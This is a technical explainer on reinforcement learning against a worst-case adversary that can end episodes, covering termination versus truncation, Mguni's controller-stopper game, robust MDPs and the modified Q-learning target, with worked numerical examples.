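# Reinforcement learning against a worst-case stopping adversary: value targets, cautious policies and their cost

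## Reinforcement learning when an episode can end early

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots, traffic lights and self-driving cars. Training usually runs in episodes, such as one game or one attempt to walk across a room. In standard methods, an episode ends at a fixed time, at a random time, or when the task is over.

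Real machines also stop because a motor fails or somebody presses a button. One proposal is to train the program as if an opponent ended every episode at the worst moment for the program. This changes one term in a standard learning rule, so this section explains the standard rule first.

### The ordinary learner

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s (such as the robot's position and speed), a set of actions a, a reward r for each step, and the probability of each next state s' given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Control theorists call whatever picks the actions the controller, which helps distinguish it from a second player when there is one.

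The controller tries to make its return as large as possible. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 today, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the controller has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 it would care about the next reward and nothing else. (One can also read γ as the probability that the episode survives another step.)

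A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The maximum of Q(s,a) over all actions a is therefore the expected return from playing on as well as possible from s, called the continuation value.

Nobody hands the controller these numbers. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience. After each step from s to s', the controller adjusts its estimate:

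Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket, r + γ max Q(s',a'), are the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted continuation value of the next state. Each update moves the estimate a fraction η of the way to the target, where η is the learning rate.

The survey illustrates this with a corridor of three cells, where stepping out of the far end gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. It sets γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The first time the controller steps out of the third cell, the value of that step becomes 1. The next time it moves from the second cell to the third, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A later move from the first cell to the second has a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of the exit spreads back one cell at a time until the learned values guide the controller towards the exit from the start.

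Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It works reliably when the states and actions fit in a table. Q-learning then converges to the correct values if the controller keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. But if the code assigns the wrong value at the end of an episode, bootstrapping spreads that error to the estimates for all the earlier steps.

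### Termination and truncation

So what number belongs there? Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the paper describing a standard library of training environments, distinguish two cases. Termination means that the task itself has reached an end, because the robot has fallen over or the game is won. No reward can follow, the value of what comes next is zero, and the target shrinks to r. Truncation means that the recording stopped for a reason outside the task, typically a time limit. The robot was still on its feet and would have gone on earning, so the target keeps its second term. One line of code covers both:

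target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × max over a' of Q(s',a')

Here "terminated" is 1 at a true end and 0 everywhere else, including at a truncation.

Gymnasium's predecessor returned a single flag, "done", for both termination and truncation, and much of the code built on it treated every ending as a termination. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, reports that in July 2022 one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, handled the difference correctly. Libraries have since changed. *Jaxnasium* (2026), for example, returns separate flags and stores the last observation of a finished episode, so that the learner can still bootstrap from it after a truncation.

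Confusing termination with truncation changes what a controller learns, as a racing example from Towers and colleagues shows. If the episode terminates at the finish line, crashing just after it carries no penalty, so the controller learns to cross at full speed. If the episode is only truncated there, the controller learns to drive as though the race continued, and it finishes more slowly and more safely.

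Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect with ordinary Q-learning in a small grid. One corner paid 50, the opposite corner paid 20, each move cost 1, and standing still was free. Episodes lasted at most three steps. They trained three controllers:

- One treated the time limit as a termination and had no clock. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.
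- One could see how many steps remained. It went for the nearest goal if there was time and otherwise stayed put.
- One treated the limit as a truncation. It learned to head for the 50 from everywhere, although no training episode was long enough to make the whole trip from the far side.

The second and third are both right, but for different tasks. Staying put is sensible if the three-step limit is part of the task, but a mistake if the limit only divides up the training data.

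A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, illustrates the size of the error. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step, never falls, and has γ = 0.99. Its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If every episode is cut off after T steps and the cutoff is wrongly counted as a termination, one update in every T has the target 1 and the others have 1 + 0.99V, so the estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V. V is then about 91 with T = 1,000 (the default in common walking simulations), 67 with T = 200, and 9 with T = 10. The error shrinks as the limit grows, and Pardo and colleagues name long limits as one reason why standard learners often perform tolerably well despite it.

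They also tested the correction on larger problems with PPO, another learning algorithm that bootstraps. A simulated one-legged robot trained only on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant gains from the same correction, especially on two simulated walkers, Ant and HalfCheetah, which often reach the time limit.

When a time limit is part of the task, reaching it counts as a termination, and the controller needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with the Last Moment problem, in which the controller can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump once for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump, but a controller that doesn't know the remaining time does best by never jumping. Not knowing when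 the episode will end is therefore enough to make a controller cautious, even without an opponent.

### A stopper with no view of the future

An opponent who can end an episode follows a stopping rule, which decides whether to stop based on what has happened so far, without seeing the future. For example, a driver looking for a parking space on the way to a theatre could follow the stopping rule "take the first free space after the church". "Take the last free space before the theatre" is not a stopping rule, because the driver would have to know whether another free space is coming. *Cutting Your Losses* (Mguni, 2019), which set out the theory of learning against a worst-case stop, uses the formal condition that at every time t, the information available up to t must determine whether the stop has already happened.

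This restriction makes the opponent much weaker. For illustration, suppose a fair coin is tossed twice, the controller wins or loses 1 on each toss, and an opponent can end the game before the first toss, between the two, or after the second. An opponent who could foresee both tosses would always stop at the lowest point, and the controller would lose 0.75 on average. If the opponent is limited to stopping rules, the controller averages zero under any rule, the same as with no opponent. "The worst possible moment" therefore means the worst moment anyone could pick with the information available at the time, not the worst in hindsight.

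The other ingredient is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, one child cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, leaving the cutter with the smaller one. The cutter gets 40% of the cake from a 60/40 cut and 50% from an even cut, so a cutter who expects the worst cuts evenly. In general, such a player works out the worst outcome the opponent can force after each option and picks the option where that outcome is best. Mathematicians write this as max min.

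In Mguni's game, the controller chooses actions, and the stopper's only move is to end the episode. If the stopper ends it in state s, the controller keeps the discounted rewards it has collected and receives a stop payoff, G(s). (Many textbooks use G for the return instead.) The stop payoff may be zero, a penalty, or the value of some fallback. In Mguni's example, a robot loses an actuator, one of the motors that move it, and has to carry on with the rest. G(s) is then the reward the robot can still earn with its remaining motors.

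Termination fixes the value of an ending in advance at zero, and truncation fixes it at the full continuation value. When an adversary can stop the episode, the learner instead uses the lower of the stop payoff and the continuation value.

### What ends an episode in practice

Mguni mainly has faults in mind, such as failed actuators and sensors, an engine that cuts out in an autonomous vehicle, or a power failure. Faults are not deliberate, and Mguni calls the adversary fictitious. Some faults occur at random, while others result from the controller's actions, as when a robot stresses a joint until it breaks.

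An episode can also end early because a person stops the agent. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a supervisor who can press an emergency stop after any action, ending the attempt. The learner can infer from a stop that something was wrong, but not what to do instead. In the paper's lunar-lander example, the supervisor steps in when the craft drops too fast near the ground. A learner trained by an earlier method only to avoid such stops stayed away from the ground altogether. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025), the human who ends the agent's run takes over the controls for a set number of steps. How bad this fallback is depends on how well the human drives.

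Time limits are probably the most common cause of early endings in training, and they apply regardless of what the controller is doing. Mguni also lists attacks on communication networks, where someone may deliberately time the ending to cause harm.

Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any early ending that the environment did not cause. This is plainly right for time limits, but much less clear for a human with a stop button, because a controller trained this way would plan as though nobody ever pressed it. Someone has to decide whether the stop is part of the problem and, if so, how the controller should expect stops to occur.

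### Where researchers disagree

In Mguni's approach, the controller learns the policy that does best against an adversary that stops the episode at the most damaging time. This requires no estimate of how likely a stop is, so a fault that happens once in ten years gets the same weight as one that happens every afternoon.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) estimates the probability of a stop instead of assuming the worst case. Its examples of an observer who can stop the episode are a passenger in a self-driving car and an operator overseeing a datacenter's cooling system. The observer becomes more annoyed with each mistake the controller makes. The probability of a stop rises with this accumulated annoyance, and the controller receives no reward after the stop. The controller learns what annoys the observer both from the steps where a stop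 occurred and from the many where none did. A very unlikely stop has little effect on the controller's plan.

A third group of papers keeps worst-case timing but applies it only to safety. Each state gets a safety margin, a number that is positive when the state is safe and negative when it is a failure. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on robot safety, defines the value of a state as the lowest margin the robot will meet from there onward if it acts as safely as it can. Task reward is not part of this value. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also separate reward and safety during training. They first train a humanoid robot to walk using ordinary rewards, then learn a separate safety value for the finished policy. They use the opposite sign convention, in which positive means unsafe. Under this approach, even a momentary collision is a reason for special caution, but a badly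 timed stop that only reduces reward is not.

Part of the dispute is over whether stops tend to come at bad moments, and whether anyone has enough data to say how often they come. The rest is about lost reward, since a controller that is always ready for the worst stop will pass up rewards that it would usually have had time to collect.

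## The case for planning against the worst possible stop

Supporters of planning against the worst stop accept the lost reward to limit the harm in the rare episode that ends at a terrible moment. They doubt that anyone can measure the risk of such an episode well enough to plan for it any other way.

### Why an average can mislead

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that expected value can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions. In an invented example, a delivery drone can earn 5 on a safe route or 10 on a shortcut over a lake, where an engine failure costs 1,000. If the engine fails on one shortcut in 1,000, the shortcut earns 8.99 on average. A learner that maximizes expected value therefore takes it every time, and over 1,000 trips there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. That risk may be acceptable to the owner of a large fleet but would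 not be to a passenger.

The shortcut is better only if the engine fails on fewer than about one trip in 200, and checking that takes many flights. Even if the real rate were one in 100, the drone would have a 5% chance of completing 300 shortcuts without a failure. A learner with that record would value the shortcut at 10, as though engines never failed.

Mguni makes up for the shortage of data with a simulated stopper that deliberately causes damaging stops, so the controller can practise against them during training. In earlier work, the learner received negative feedback from the environment only on the rare occasions when something broke.

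Even a well-measured failure rate doesn't show when failures are most likely. If motors tend to fail under heavy load, or an attacker chooses when to strike, the average hourly rate understates the risk at those times.

Mguni also argues that the usual ways of making a learner careful don't represent a system that abruptly stops. Some methods penalise actions with uncertain results, and others shift probability towards bad next states. Both instead make the learner more cautious throughout the task.

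### From stopping games to a learning controller

The mathematics predates the application. In 1967 Eugene Dynkin studied games in which two players watch a random process that neither can control, and either player can stop the game. *On the saddle point of a zero-sum stopper vs. singular-controller game* (2024) traces the version in which one player controls the process and the other stops the game to Maitra and Sudderth, who analysed it in discrete time, and to Karatzas and Sudderth, who extended it to continuous time.

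Reinforcement learning arrived at worst-case planning separately, in 1994. Heger presented a counterpart to Q-learning that minimises the worst-case total discounted cost. This criterion treats every chance event as hostile. Offered a free bet that wins 100 with probability 0.99 and loses 1 otherwise, a controller using it would value the bet at −1 and decline. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper on the same problem, calls worst-case optimality "typically too restrictive", and for bets like this one it is hard to disagree. (A stopper is a milder opponent, because it cannot change how the dice fall. Chance events keep their ordinary probabilities, and only the time of the ending is hostile.)

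The other 1994 paper, Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with a real opponent. A policy may do very well against one opponent and badly against another, so Littman judged each policy by how it does against the opponent it does worst against. The resulting algorithm, minimax-Q, is Q-learning with a max min over both players' choices in place of the maximum over the learner's own actions.

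Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple version of soccer played on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, while the minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%. A perfect minimax policy would have broken even.

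Against an opponent that moved at random, all four policies won more than 99% of their games, but preparing for a strong opponent made the two minimax-Q learners slower to win. They finished 6,500 and 7,200 games in 100,000 steps, while the ordinary Q-learner trained against the random player finished 11,300.

The soccer result is only indirect evidence for training against a stopper. Soccer players move at the same time, so a predictable player, one that always makes the same move in the same position, can be blocked forever. Littman attributes the Q-learners' result of zero largely to this. A stopper sees the current state before deciding, so the players in effect take turns. Littman notes that in games with turns, some predictable policy is always as good as the best random one. An ordinary Q-learner may still do badly against a stopper, but not because it is predictable.

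Mguni combined the two lines of work in 2019, with a controller that doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance and must learn to play against a stopper. Earlier studies of continuous-time games of this type assumed complete knowledge of the environment and required solving partial differential equations, which is practical only for systems with very few variables.

### The game and its value

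Let π be the controller's policy and τ the time at which the stopper's rule ends the episode. Starting from state s, the two players fight over one number:

V(s) = max over π, min over τ, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) + γ^τ G(s_τ) ]

E stands for the expected value. If the stopper never acts, the last term disappears and the controller receives its ordinary return.

Mguni calls G a cost but adds it to the total, so a penalty has to be a negative number. The paper's formula also includes the reward of step τ, while its recursive equation includes only G when the stopper acts. The version above follows the recursive equation.

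The order of max and min matters. As written, the controller commits to a policy and the stopper picks the most harmful reply. With the order reversed, the stopper commits to a rule and the controller replies. The controller does at least as well in the reversed order, because it knows the stopper's rule before choosing a policy. In many games it does much better. For example, if one child hides a coin in one hand and another guesses which hand, whoever has to reveal their choice first loses.

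A game has a value when best play by both sides gives the same payoff whichever player announces a plan first. The controller can then guarantee itself at least that payoff whatever the stopper does, and the stopper can prevent it from getting more. Mguni proves that the controller-stopper game has a value and that the controller can achieve it with a policy that depends only on the current state. Someone training a controller therefore has a definite number to learn.

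The proof that this number can be computed rests on the recursive equation:

V(s) = min { G(s), max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ E V(s') ] }

One starts with any guess for V, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 1% of its original size, and with γ = 0.99 it takes 459. The value of the game is the only function that satisfies the equation exactly.

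In *Feedback Stopping Rules in Path-Dependent Controller-Stopper Games*, Perninge (2026) proves a related result for continuous-time systems whose behaviour may depend on their entire past. (The roles are reversed there: the controller minimises and the stopper maximises.) Earlier work let the stopper's plan react to the controller's actions, which in practice would require the stopper to observe those actions as they happen or the controller to announce them. Perninge shows that a stopper who sees only the path of the state does just as well. This helps justify modelling faults this way, because a fault depends on the machine's condition and not on what the controller is planning.

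### When the stopper strikes

Suppose the episode has reached state s at step t and the controller's running total is C. If the stopper ends the episode, the controller finishes with C + γᵗG(s). If the stopper waits, the controller can expect C plus γᵗ times the continuation value, which assumes that both sides play well from then on and so allows for a later stop. C appears in both sums, so the stopper can ignore it. Mguni derives the stopper's best rule, which is to stop the first time that G(s) is no greater than the continuation value.

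Mguni also states the rule in terms of the value of the game, V, so that the stopper stops as soon as G(s) ≤ V(s). The two versions agree because V(s) is the smaller of G(s) and the continuation value, so it never exceeds G(s) and equals it exactly when the continuation value is at least G(s). Perninge calls the continuous-time version a first-contact principle, because the stopper waits until the value of the game touches the stop payoff.

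Under this rule, the stopper ends the episode when the controller would gain by continuing, which is often when things are going well. For example, a controller might be able to accept a loss of 3 now to receive 10 at the next step, with a stop payoff of zero and no discounting. Once it has taken the loss, its continuation value is 10, so the stopper ends the episode and leaves it with −3. A controller that plans for this will not take the loss. But if the controller has already received 10 and still has to take a loss of 3, the stopper lets the episode continue, because stopping would spare the controller that loss.

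The same mathematics applies when the roles are reversed, so that the learner decides when to stop and an adversary picks the worst transitions. An asset owner who must choose when to sell but trusts no forecast of the price faces a problem like this. Mguni proves that the best stopping time is the same in both problems, so a method that solves one also solves the other. *Robust Exploratory Stopping under Ambiguity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a learning algorithm for robust stopping in continuous time. The learner experiments with when to stop, and as the weight on experimenting shrinks to zero, the learner's stopping time approaches the best one.

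### How much the opponent knows

Mguni's stopper, which follows a stopping rule, lies between two other opponents in how much information it can use. A fixed-time opponent must choose its stopping time before the episode starts and can't change it. An all-seeing opponent knows every random outcome in advance and picks the worst moment to stop.

Hold the controller's policy fixed, and let X_k be its final total if the episode ends at step k, including the stop payoff. Then

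min over k of E[X_k] ≥ min over τ of E[X_τ] ≥ E[ min over k of X_k ]

The fixed-time opponent is on the left, the stopper in the middle and the all-seeing opponent on the right. The controller does worse as the opponent learns more, because an opponent with more information still has every option it had with less. The stopper can use a fixed time as its rule, such as "stop at step 5", and the all-seeing opponent can stop whenever a given stopping rule would.

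Two small games show where the gaps come from. The calculations are illustrative and not taken from these papers. In both games, there is no discounting, the stop payoff is zero, and the opponent may stop at any point, including before the first move.

In the first game, the running total starts at 0, moves to +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin, and then returns to 0. A fixed-time opponent can't lower the average total, which is 0 at every step. A stopper ends the game if the total is −1 and otherwise lets it return to 0, which gives an average of −0.5. Foresight wouldn't help the stopper do better, because the return to 0 is already certain.

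The second game is the pair of independent coin tosses from the previous section, in which a stopper achieves nothing and an all-seeing opponent brings the average down to −0.75. (The lowest points of the four equally likely sequences are 0, 0, −1 and −2.)

If the controller plays one game after the other without a break, the three opponents produce three different results:

| | Up or down, then back to 0 | Two independent tosses | Both in a row |
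|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent fixes the time in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopper follows a stopping rule | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All-seeing opponent | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

The ordering also explains why the worst-case value is useful when faults are random and nobody is attacking. On average, a fault whose timing is independent of the episode does no more damage than a stop at the worst fixed time, and a fault that responds to load or wear does no more than the most damaging stopping rule. So a controller that can secure 40 against the stopper will average at least 40 whether faults arrive at a steady rate, cluster under stress or follow an attacker's plan, and the designer doesn't need to know which. I think this is the best argument for the approach, though the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the environment model and the choice of G.

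It also requires that whatever causes the stop has no more information about the future than the state reveals. If a supervisor in the game of two tosses knows in advance how the second coin will land, they can stop after the first toss whenever the second would win. This lowers the controller's average result to −0.5, whereas no stopping rule without that knowledge can bring it below 0. A human operator with a weather forecast that the robot lacks has a similar advantage.

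Training against an all-seeing opponent would be more pessimistic and also harder, because the best action would depend on past rewards as well as the current state. With a stop payoff of zero and no discounting, the controller ends up with the lowest running total of the whole episode. Suppose it must choose at the last step between losing 1 for certain and a gamble that loses 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. If its total is at its lowest point so far, the gamble is better, since it lowers the minimum by 0.75 on average instead of 1. If its total is 1 above its lowest point, the certain loss is better, since it sets no new low, while the gamble lowers the minimum by 0.5 on average.

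*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows how to handle goals of this kind, where the quantity to maximise is not a plain sum of rewards. The method adds a summary of past rewards to the state and changes the rewards so that they add up to the desired quantity. One example is maximising the highest running total of an episode. Reversing the signs turns this into the all-seeing opponent's problem. The state then needs one extra number, d, the height of the current total above its lowest point so far. After a reward r, the controller is credited with min(0, r + d), and d changes to max(0, d + r). Ordinary Q-learning can then be used.

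Their experiments had no stopper and tested other objectives. In a two-step problem where the goal was to maximise the smaller of two rewards, the best second action depended on the first reward. Their method found the best policy, and earlier methods without the extra memory did not. A simulated lunar lander trained with a penalty on its highest speed during the descent also achieved a better trade-off between ordinary score and top speed than one penalised for its squared speed at every step. These results support adding memory when the goal depends on an extreme value, but they are no reason to prefer an all-seeing opponent. No fault or attacker can see the future, so Mguni's stopper is the more sensible model.

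### The stopper as an uncertain environment

We can also describe the same problem without an opponent. In a robust Markov decision process, the controller knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst member of that set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who noticed its resemblance to a two-player game. We can call the imaginary second player "nature".

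Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists worst-case play in games and robust control as counterparts, but warns that two models can look alike without having the same solutions. Here the match is exact, as a short derivation shows. Add one new state, "ended", where the controller stays forever and earns nothing. After each action, nature has two options. It can allow the normal transition, with reward r(s,a), or send the controller to "ended", with reward G(s). The worst-case value then satisfies

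V(s) = max over a of min { G(s), r(s,a) + γ E V(s') }

G(s) does not depend on the action, so the max can move inside the min, and the result is Mguni's recursive equation.

The translation gives an independent way to prove the main existence result. Grand-Clément shows that when states and actions are finite and nature can choose separately for each pair of state and action, the worst-case problem has a value, even if nature has as few as two options. The controller also has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Nature gains nothing from remembering the past or changing its choices over time, so a stopper needs only a fixed list of states in which to stop.

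Grand-Clément also compares three versions of the problem, in which nature observes the current state and action, the state alone, or neither before it chooses. When nature can choose separately for each state-action pair, all three versions have the same value. Seeing the controller's action therefore doesn't help the stopper, which agrees with Perninge's result in continuous time.

In the robust version, the probability of a stop is unknown and can take any value between 0 and 1, separately in each state. The expected result is linear in that probability, so the worst case always occurs at 0 or 1, and the answer is the same as for a stopper who decides in each state whether to stop. A cautious controller that knows nothing about how often stops occur therefore plans as if it faced such a stopper.

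Most designers know a little more than that. Suppose the continuation value is 100, the stop payoff is 0, and the chance of a stop at the next step is between 0 and 1%. The worst-case value for that step is then 99, whereas an unrestricted stopper would reduce it to 0. Grand-Clément notes that applications usually build the set of possible probabilities around an estimate from data and allow for errors up to a certain size. This partly answers the complaint that worst-case planning is too restrictive. But it requires someone to supply a bound such as the 1%, and the original argument for assuming a worst-case stopper was that nobody could do so.

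Other kinds of knowledge can make the problem harder. If an engineer believes that faults occur at the same unknown rate in every state, the adversary must choose one rate for the whole system instead of a separate rate for each state, and the convenient results above may fail. Grand-Clément shows that when restrictions link different states, the best policy may need to remember the past, and even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Giving the stopper complete freedom is unrealistic, but it keeps the calculation simple.

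A stopper is also a narrow adversary by current standards. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adversarial training in which the attacker may interfere with any part of the process, from what the controller observes to how the environment responds to its actions. A controller trained only against a stopper has no protection against false sensor readings while the episode continues.

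## How Q-learning changes when the worst stop is assumed

A stopper has only one move, so Q-learning needs only a small change to plan for it. The change follows from the recursive equation for the value of the game:

V(s) = min { G(s), max over a of E[ r + γV(s') ] }

The stopper leaves the controller with the lower of the stop payoff and the continuation value. V appears on both sides of the equation because the stopper faces the same choice again in the next state, s'.

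### The worst-case target

Let Q(s,a) be the expected result of taking action a in state s, once the stopper has let the step go ahead:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γV(s') ]

The continuation value of s is the highest of these numbers, so V(s) = min{G(s), max over a of Q(s,a)}. Putting this in place of V(s') leaves an equation in Q alone:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ min { G(s'), max over a' of Q(s',a') } ]

The learner doesn't know the probabilities behind the average E, but every step it takes provides one sample of the expression inside. With the current estimates filled in, that sample is the worst-case target:

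r + γ min { G(s'), max over a' of Q(s',a') }

If G(s') is higher than any return the controller could earn, the minimum has no effect and the update is ordinary Q-learning. If G(s') is lower than any possible return, the stopper always ends the process after one step, and the controller chooses its action by r + γG(s') alone.

When the next state is random, the minimum is taken in each possible state before averaging. For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a continuation value of 10 or one with −10, and the stop payoff is 0. The stopper sees which state has come up, stops in the good one and waits in the bad one, so the controller gets −5 on average. Averaging first would give 0, which is the value if the stopper has to decide before seeing the next state.

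The same point explains why the learner estimates Q rather than V. In the equation for V, the maximum is outside the average, so the learner would need the average result of every action before it could compare them, which a single step doesn't provide. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1999), in *Optimal Stopping of Markov Processes*, credit Watkins with first recognising the benefit of moving the maximum inside the average.

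### The algorithm in steps

When there are few enough states and actions to list in a table, the whole method is as follows:

1. Set every Q(s,a) to a starting value, such as 0.
2. In the current state s, usually take the action with the highest Q(s,a), and now and then a random one.
3. Observe the reward r and the next state s'.
4. Find the highest entry for s', compare it with G(s'), and keep the lower number.
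5. Multiply that number by γ and add r to get the target. If the task itself ended at s', the target is just r.
6. Move Q(s,a) a fraction η of the way to the target.
7. Carry on from s', even if the stopper would have ended the episode there.

Only the comparison in step 4 is new. As in ordinary Q-learning, a time limit that just divides up the training data does not change the target.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023) describes a method for other adversaries, in which the table has an entry for every combination of state, controller action and opponent action. With 1,000 states and ten actions on each side, that makes 100,000 entries. When the opponent has too many options for a table, designers often train a second neural network to play its part. A stopper needs neither the larger table nor the second network, because its best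 move is to stop or wait, whichever has the lower value. The value of stopping is G(s'), and the value of waiting is already in the controller's own table.

The machine also never has to break down during training, because the algorithm calculates the effect of a stop without carrying it out. However, somebody has to supply G, which is easy if it is zero or a fixed penalty. In Mguni's example of the robot that loses a motor, the designer has to estimate G first, perhaps with a separate run of ordinary Q-learning restricted to the remaining motors.

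Errors in the stop payoff G don't build up. Suppose every G(s) is wrong by at most ε, and let D be the largest resulting error in V. The error in any V(s) is at most the larger of ε, from the stop payoff, and γD, from the values of later states. So D ≤ max(ε, γD), and since γ is below 1, D can't exceed ε. In ordinary Q-learning, an error of ε in the reward at every step can add up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

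### Four short reward sequences

Suppose a controller has four options at the start. Each gives one reward immediately and another a step later, after which the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9 and the stop payoff is 0. (The example is illustrative and not taken from any of these papers.)

| Option | Rewards | Running total after one step | Running total after two steps | Ordinary value | Worst-case value |
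|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | −3, +10 | −3 | 6 | 6 | −3 |
| Steady | +1, +1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Delayed harm | +5, −8 | 5 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Idle | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary controller invests, while one that expects the worst stop takes the steady option. Since nothing here is random, the ordinary value is the final running total and the worst-case value is the lower of the two totals. (The stopper could also end the episode before the first reward, in which case the choice of option makes no difference.)

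With the worst-case target, later losses lower earlier estimates, but later gains above the stop payoff do not raise them. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and η = 1. The first time the controller invests, both methods set the estimate for the first step to −3 and the estimate for the second to 10. The next time, the ordinary target for the first step is −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, while the worst-case target is −3 + 0.9 × min{0, 10} = −3, so the later reward never raises the earlier estimate. With delayed harm, both methods first set the two estimates to 5 and −8, and on the next attempt both change the first to 5 + 0.9 × (−8) = −2.2.

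When the stop payoff is zero, the second term of the target is never positive, so an action can't be worth more than its immediate reward and later gains can't make up for an earlier loss. Gains that come first still offset later losses. A reward of +5 followed by −3 has a worst-case value of 2.3, which is higher than that of the steady option. In the opposite order, the same rewards have a worst-case value of −3, although ordinary Q-learning would still assign them a value of 1.5.

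The rule also makes the controller short-sighted about gains. It ranks +1 followed by +1 above +0.9 followed by +100, because the rule has the stopper end the episode before the second reward in both cases. The controller would count some of the later reward if the stop payoff were higher, or if the target were softened so that the stopper decides only with some assumed probability κ.

The example also shows why step 7 matters. Suppose the training program ended the episode whenever the stopper's rule called for it. After the first reward of the delayed-harm option, the estimate for the next step is still at its starting value of 0, which equals the stop payoff, so the stopper ends the episode. The controller never receives the −8, so its estimate for the option stays at 5, and it chooses that option even though the worst-case value is −2.2. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference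 Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) describes the standard method for ordinary stopping problems, which avoids this error by collecting all the data from a policy that always continues.

### Why the estimates settle

A short proof shows that replacing a maximum with a minimum over a maximum doesn't make learning unstable, at least when the estimates are stored in a table. The proof starts with any two tables of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, where D is the largest difference between matching entries. It then updates every entry of both tables, using exact averages instead of samples.

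- In any next state s', the highest entries of the two tables differ by at most D. No entry of Q₁ is more than D above the matching entry of Q₂, so neither is its maximum, and the same holds the other way round.
- Taking the lower of each maximum and the same G(s') can't widen the gap. If both maxima are above G(s'), the gap disappears. If only one is, it moves closer to the other. If neither is, nothing changes.
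- The reward r is the same for both tables and cancels. Averaging over next states can't produce a gap larger than the largest one, and multiplying by γ shrinks it.

The updated tables therefore differ by at most γD, which makes the update a γ-contraction. So repeated updates approach a single table from any starting point, as with the recursive equation for V.

In practice, Q-learning updates one entry at a time from random samples, so convergence also depends on how it collects and uses them. The conditions are the same as for ordinary Q-learning. The table must be finite, rewards and stop payoffs must be bounded, and every action must be tried repeatedly in every state. The learning rate must also shrink so that the rates for each entry add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. Setting η = 1/n at the nth update of an entry meets both learning-rate conditions. With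 η = 1/n², the rates add up to only about 1.64, and learning can stall before it reaches the right value. With a constant η of 0.1, the squares add up to infinity, and random rewards keep the estimates fluctuating.

Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that minimax Q-learning converges, and the stopper's game is a special case. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, study games in which only one player can act in each state. The stopper's game fits if each state is split into two, one where the stopper decides and one where the controller acts. Anderson and colleagues prove that if such a game has no randomness and always ends within a fixed time, Q-learning with η = 1 and all estimates starting at 0 finds the exact answer after finitely many updates, even without discounting. In the four-option example, two attempts at each option are enough.

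In large games, designers must end training before the controller has seen every state. Anderson and colleagues show that this is riskier with an opponent than without one. A single player can stay within the states it has explored, where its estimates may be accurate, but an opponent may move the game into unexplored states, and the controller may then receive much less than its table predicted. They demonstrated this in Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, using a scenario with about a billion states and 16 ready-made opponents. The red team's policy, trained with ordinary exploration, scored below its estimate against some of the 16. After about 500,000 episodes of training that also included those opponents, both teams did at least as well as their tables predicted against all of them.

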